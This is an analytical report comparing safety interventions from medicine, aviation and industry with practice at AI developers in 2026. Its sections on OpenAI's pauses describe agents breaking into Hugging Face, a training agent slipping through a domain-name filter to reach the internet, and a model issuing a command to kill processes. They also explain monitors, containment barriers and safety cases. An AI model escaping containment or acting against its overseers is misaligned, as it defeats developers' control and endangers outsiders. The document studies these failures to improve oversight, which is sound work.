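Training appears in this table partly because it is easy to test. A researcher can randomly assign 100 nurses to a course, but would struggle to persuade 40 hospitals to randomize how many projects they run. It would be a mistake to choose training over project calendars because it is easier to test.

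### Safety stand-downs

In a safety stand-down, an organization stops normal work for a day or longer so that staff can go over hazards and procedures. Armed forces use stand-downs after clusters of accidents. In April 2023, the US Army grounded its aviators, except those on critical missions, after two helicopter collisions had killed 12 soldiers within a month. Crews had to complete safety training before they flew again. In the fiscal year that began that October, the Army's rate of the most serious flight accidents was 1.90 per 100,000 flight hours, the highest since 2007. The rate might have been higher without the stand-down, but the episode is not evidence that it helped.

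A favorable result would also be hard to interpret. If a fleet averages one serious accident a month and its commander orders a stand-down after any month with four, the next month will average one even if the stand-down has no effect, so accidents will seem to have fallen by 75%. No controlled study of stand-downs appears to exist, and a before-and-after comparison of this kind will nearly always make them look effective.

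A badly designed stand-down also creates a backlog. For example, a team might be able to review 100 software changes a week and receive 95. If its reviewers spend two weeks on safety training while the programmers keep writing code, 190 changes pile up. The team can then reduce the backlog by only five changes a week, so clearing it takes 38 weeks. A stand-down should therefore pause the programmers' work as well as the reviewers', to keep the backlog from forming.

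### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two triggers for the first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the top level in the company's preparedness framework.

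Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff tightened the barriers around the test environments, attacked those environments to look for holes, and extended automatic monitoring.

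When OpenAI announced its partial pause on August 18, smaller training runs were continuing, while the largest planned run was still on hold. Many jobs that used Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its own safeguards good enough to prevent behavior that might require such a pause, and that neither company was stopping altogether.

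About a month later, OpenAI had to stop again. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filter for domain names, the system that turns web addresses into network locations, and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This is apparently the incident Robinson cited, in which the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to test it.

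Training resumed on October 1, with no live internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now work with a stored version of the web. But the agent that got out in September was already supposed to be using a stored copy, and the barrier around that copy failed. The protection therefore depends on the barrier.

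During the second pause, OpenAI also proposed a rule much like management of change. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such documentation helped in the September incident, when staff could see at once which part of the argument was wrong because OpenAI had written down its assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. But a document can be wrong for years, as the Nimrod's safety case was. OpenAI's rule applies to a training run, whereas the British guidance would also require an assessment when a company merges two safety teams.

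OpenAI has published no measurement of whether either pause made its work safer. The closest evidence is from July, after it had paused internal access to a single model and added safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The reported improvement is evidence for the safeguards rather than the pause, although engineers may have needed the pause to install them.

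According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In September, two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If that person hesitated for two hours, the delay would still be long.

The incidents are a poor guide to the effect of the pauses. The August work did not prevent the September escape, but it may have prevented others. OpenAI could have measured the effect by giving the same team of attackers two weeks to look for ways out before the pause and two weeks after it, then comparing how many they found.

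The pauses also did not test whether relief helps tired staff. They slowed the training of new models, but within a few weeks engineers had to adopt stronger isolation, new network rules and a new monitoring system, and move their jobs to different environments. This probably increased their change load, but OpenAI has not published their hours or any measure of their fatigue. It admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

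Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These outsiders, with a fresh view, found them even though OpenAI had spent most of two pauses looking for vulnerabilities.

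## Interventions on checking, reporting and outside oversight

METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's systems that its staff had missed, so finding some may take a different checker as well as more time. An organization can change how people check without changing its pace or workload, for example by giving them a checklist, protecting those who report mistakes or letting in an inspector. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly in operating rooms, far more thoroughly than pauses.

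### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, check that antibiotics have gone in on time, and count the instruments at the end.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied its introduction at 101 hospitals in Ontario, and Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomized trial in Norway. The figures below come from *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies by de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016).

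| Study | Operations | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11% and 7% |
| Urbach, Ontario | 215,741 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Haugen, Norway | 5,295 | 1.6% and 1.0% | 19.9% and 11.5% |

The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and the gains were uneven. At the hospital in the Philippines, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, almost entirely because fewer wounds became infected. Five of the eight hospitals had no statistically significant change.

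In Ontario, neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. A rough calculation puts the true change in deaths somewhere between a fall of 0.13 percentage points and a rise of 0.01. If the checklist had cut deaths by nearly half, as in the eight-country study, the fall would have been about 0.33 points, so the Ontario data rule out an effect that large but not a small benefit. A fall of 0.06 points would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would justify a few minutes per operation.

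One explanation is that surgery in Ontario was already safer, with less left to fix. In de Jager and colleagues' review, three-quarters of the studies from developing countries found a significant fall in deaths, while none from developed countries did. Another explanation is that many teams were not really using the checklist. Ontario hospitals, which were required to publish how often they used it, reported near-complete use. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial on the study that a hospital can report full use while its teams merely tick the boxes.

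The Norwegian trial supports introducing checklists carefully. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order, after standardized lectures. Those that had not yet started served as the comparison. Complications fell by 42%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Five specialties are very few to randomize. By design, most operations with the checklist also took place later than most of those without it, so any general improvement over the ten months could inflate the result unless the analysis fully corrects for it.

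Better preparation therefore fits the results, though it is partly an explanation after the fact, as it was for hospital record systems. De Jager and colleagues warn that only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group from the same period, and that many hospitals combined the checklist with teamwork training. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in Scotland, but the checklist was introduced there as part of a national safety program, so its share of that drop is unknown.

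Comparing teams that complete a surgical checklist with teams that don't is also weak evidence of the checklist's effect. In a British study of 6,714 operations, the complication rate was 11.2% with a completed checklist and 16.9% without. But teams are more likely to skip the checklist in emergency surgery, where patients are more likely to do badly whether or not the team completes it.

An AI company could copy the surgical checklist's format in a day. A release checklist might cover whether the safety tests finished, who read the failures and who can switch the model off. It should help tired engineers because they no longer have to remember the steps. But surgeons knew before 2008 that giving antibiotics late raises the risk of infection, and nobody has comparable evidence about which items belong on a checklist for a new model. De Jager and colleagues also warn that box-ticking can give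 staff a false sense of security, which is worse than having no checklist if it leads a manager to drop another check.

### Training teams to challenge each other

A checklist helps little if the nurse who notices a problem stays silent. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a US Veterans Health Administration program that trained whole surgical teams to speak up. Hospitals closed their operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthetists and nurses could train together. Staff practiced challenging one another over risks and began holding briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Coaches then followed up for a year.

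The death rate fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training, from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000 operations after adjustment for how sick the patients were. At the 34 hospitals that had not yet received it, the adjusted rate fell by 7%, from 15 to 14. Each additional three months in the program was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, as expected if the training works.

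The administration did not choose the hospitals at random, and the trained ones started with more deaths and so had more room to improve. A smaller British study of teamwork training, included in de Jager and colleagues' review, had the opposite result. Complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% in the trained group and fell from 27.1% to 25.7% in the comparison group, a relative worsening of 6.7 percentage points. Both courses lasted one day, but coaching continued for only six weeks in the British program, compared with a year in the other, which may partly explain why only the longer program seemed to help.

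Training of this kind acts on psychological safety more than on workload, so it might help with the silence that You et al. found among tired nurses. It is unlikely to work quickly. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* reports that staff ratings of managers' support for patient safety rose from 2.83 in 2009 to 3.15 in 2017 at the Norwegian hospital that took part in the checklist trial. This was the largest change in any part of the survey. It took eight years, a checklist trial and a wider safety program, whereas NASA had wanted to transform its culture in three years.

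### What happens to incident reports

Aviation's best-known reporting scheme exists because a warning at one airline did not reach pilots at another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

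The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty for it. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends alerts when one describes an urgent hazard.

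The scheme clearly persuades people to report, and its alerts have led to corrected charts and procedures. Its effect on accidents is unknown. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same years, and no country's airlines served as a comparison group.

Hospitals copied the idea with less success. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting systems and found some evidence that reports led to changes in local procedures, but little evidence that patients did better or that managers changed the conditions that produce errors. One reason may be that hospitals collect far more reports than they use. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports included written recommendations on preventing a repeat.

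Regulators have also used report counts to judge hospitals. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no significant association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. This is consistent with Edmondson's suspicion that report counts reflect openness more than danger.

For an AI developer, the more useful part of the aviation scheme is probably who receives the reports. OpenAI's disclosure procedure sends flagged cases to OpenAI's own teams, and legal reporting duties fall on companies, not on engineers who are afraid to speak. A neutral body could take confidential reports from staff at every developer, remove the names, and warn the other developers about a gap in a type of test environment that several of them use. AI developers appear to have no such body. Keeping reporters anonymous would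 be harder than in aviation, because perhaps six people in the world might know about a particular training run.

### Random inspections

Outside inspection has the best evidence of any measure here because California's workplace safety agency picks some employers in hazardous industries for inspection at random. Inspectors normally visit workplaces with many injuries or complaints, which differ from other workplaces before the visit. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) therefore warns that ordinary comparisons, even with statistical matching, can produce highly inaccurate results.

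*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

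A fall of 9.4% is modest, and the interval almost reaches zero. But it was measured in real workplaces on an outcome that people care about, and most safety measures lack evidence of that kind. Some of the fall could come from employers reporting fewer injuries after a visit, although inspectors also check injury records, which should raise the count.

California's inspectors check workplaces against written rules and can fine employers who break them. Any inspector would count a missing saw guard as a violation. AI has few such rules, and there are too few leading developers to randomize inspections among them. The lottery would still work inside a company. If outside assessors picked 10 of a developer's 200 regular safety tests at random each month and examined them closely, any given test would have a 46% chance of being examined within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Staff could not know which tests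 they could skimp on undetected, and after a year the company could compare how often staff had skipped steps in examined and unexamined tests.

### Approval boards and senior sign-off

Many large organizations ask a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve significant software changes. In the 2019 report from Google's DORA program, respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside body or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be on the slowest and least reliable teams. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommended that a colleague on the same team review each change and that automated tests catch problems the reviewer misses.

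A board can delay changes without making them safer. If it meets once a week, a finished change waits three and a half days on average. Teams then save up their work for the meeting, and when a release of 20 changes breaks something, any of the 20 could be the cause. The board's members also depend on the team for their information, as the members of NASA's Flight Readiness Review did.

The DORA result comes from a one-time survey, so it can't show that boards make teams worse. A bank with fragile old systems has more reason to set up a board than a new company does. If the bank has no more failures than the new company, its board may be doing some good. The survey also concerns ordinary failures such as outages. It has little bearing on rare disasters, where a week's delay might be justified.

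In March 2026, after a series of outages at Amazon's online store, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing had listed such changes among the factors behind a run of incidents. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

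If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer reading the code might have missed the problem, because the fault was in the documentation. Keeping the wiki up to date would have been the better safeguard, but documentation falls behind during rapid change.

The workload is another difficulty. Suppose a team has two senior engineers, and the eight others each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week. Each senior engineer then has 40 changes to approve, which takes ten hours a week at 15 minutes apiece. If AI triples the team's output, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, approvals take each of them 30 hours, and they will probably start approving changes without reading them. Limiting the rule to changes that could take down the whole store would make it more likely that someone reads those changes. Amazon has published no figures on outages with and without sign-off, so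 the rule's effect on outages is unknown.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside groups used to do most of their testing of AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a monitoring product and now works as an embedded assessor. The argument is still sound, since testing only the finished model cannot catch a failure that happens during training.

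In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors in. The table gives the terms for four of these arrangements.

| Assessor | Company | Access | Main limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some of what employees say |
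| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who analyze models' internal workings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders who see the material and publish their conclusions are meant to fill that gap.

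METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would have been especially useful.

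OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are looser than a year earlier. Under the contracts described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed written approval before publishing their work. Now Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the full version. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to disclose any refusal by OpenAI to grant more access and explain how it affected the conclusions.

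The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because an unreleased model can do harm, and the September escape happened during training. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like." In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of Sam Altman's September 12 pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. That criticism seems right for now, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

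Assessors are in a stronger position if they can walk away without losing income. Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for these assessments, though the companies supply computing power and access. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). NASA's centers paid for their own safety offices between the two shuttle accidents, which is a poor precedent for this arrangement. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

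The assessors may also have little say in what happens next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in decisions. A California inspector can issue a fine, whereas Transluce can complain to a committee of the board. That is more than most outside testers could do before, but the company still decides how to respond.

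The announced work at OpenAI covers models, training and monitoring, but not whether the staff who do the checking are tired or hurried. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. These are sensible priorities, but they leave the safety climate unmeasured. An embedded team could survey staff about it, since nobody has published such a survey, and count skipped checks at the same time. Staff might answer outsiders more frankly than their own managers. The team should request data sparingly, because every request takes an engineer's time.

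### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The developer or operator must make the argument, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to go ahead, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it was on the engineers who wanted to delay.

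OpenAI now writes safety cases for its frontier training runs, and its agreement allows Transluce to read the documentation. A simplified case might claim that a model in training cannot harm outsiders because it has no internet access, a monitor would detect an escape, and staff could stop the run in time. Of these three safeguards, only the monitor worked as intended in the September 2026 escape.

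The reliability of a case depends on how its parts combine. If it rests on 20 assumptions that must all hold, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. If it rests on three barriers, any one of which would prevent harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Real barriers often share a weakness, such as relying on the same tired person on call, so the chance that they all fail is usually higher than this.

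The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the standard warning about failed checking. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left more than 40% of the hazards it had listed "open" and another 30% "unclassified." Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off the work without reading the reports. Fatigue isn't needed to explain these failures. The Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and QinetiQ all assumed that an old aircraft with a good record was safe, and the safety case confirmed that belief.

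In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the more general objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She found little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and would rather have analysts look for ways the system could fail. OpenAI could partly answer this by paying a separate team to attack each safety case. It could also plant 20 false claims in draft safety cases and count how many its reviewers caught, first in a quiet month and then in the weeks before a launch. This test would be cheap and would directly measure how haste affects a safety check.

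Nobody appears to have run such a test, or any controlled study of embedded assessors, safety cases or senior sign-off at an AI company. The best-supported measures come from workplaces that count injuries and deaths every month.

| Intervention | Best study | Effect | Main doubt about using it in AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist | Haugen: five specialties adopted it in random order | Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but Ontario saw no significant gain | Nobody knows which items belong on the list |
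| Team training | Neily: 74 trained hospitals and 34 still waiting, not randomized | Deaths fell by 18%, compared with 7% | A smaller controlled study found more complications |
| Incident reporting | Stavropoulou: review of 43 studies | Some local changes, little evidence of better outcomes | Busy staff may not act on the reports |
| Random inspection | Levine: 409 inspected workplaces and 409 controls | 9.4% fewer injuries, 26% lower injury costs | Few written standards to inspect against |
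| Outside approval of changes | DORA: one-time survey | Slower delivery, no fewer failures | The survey does not cover rare disasters |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | None | Unknown | Senior engineers may approve without reading |
| Embedded assessors | None | Unknown | The company controls access and can remove evidence |
| Safety cases | None with a control group | Unknown | Authors look for evidence that the system is safe |
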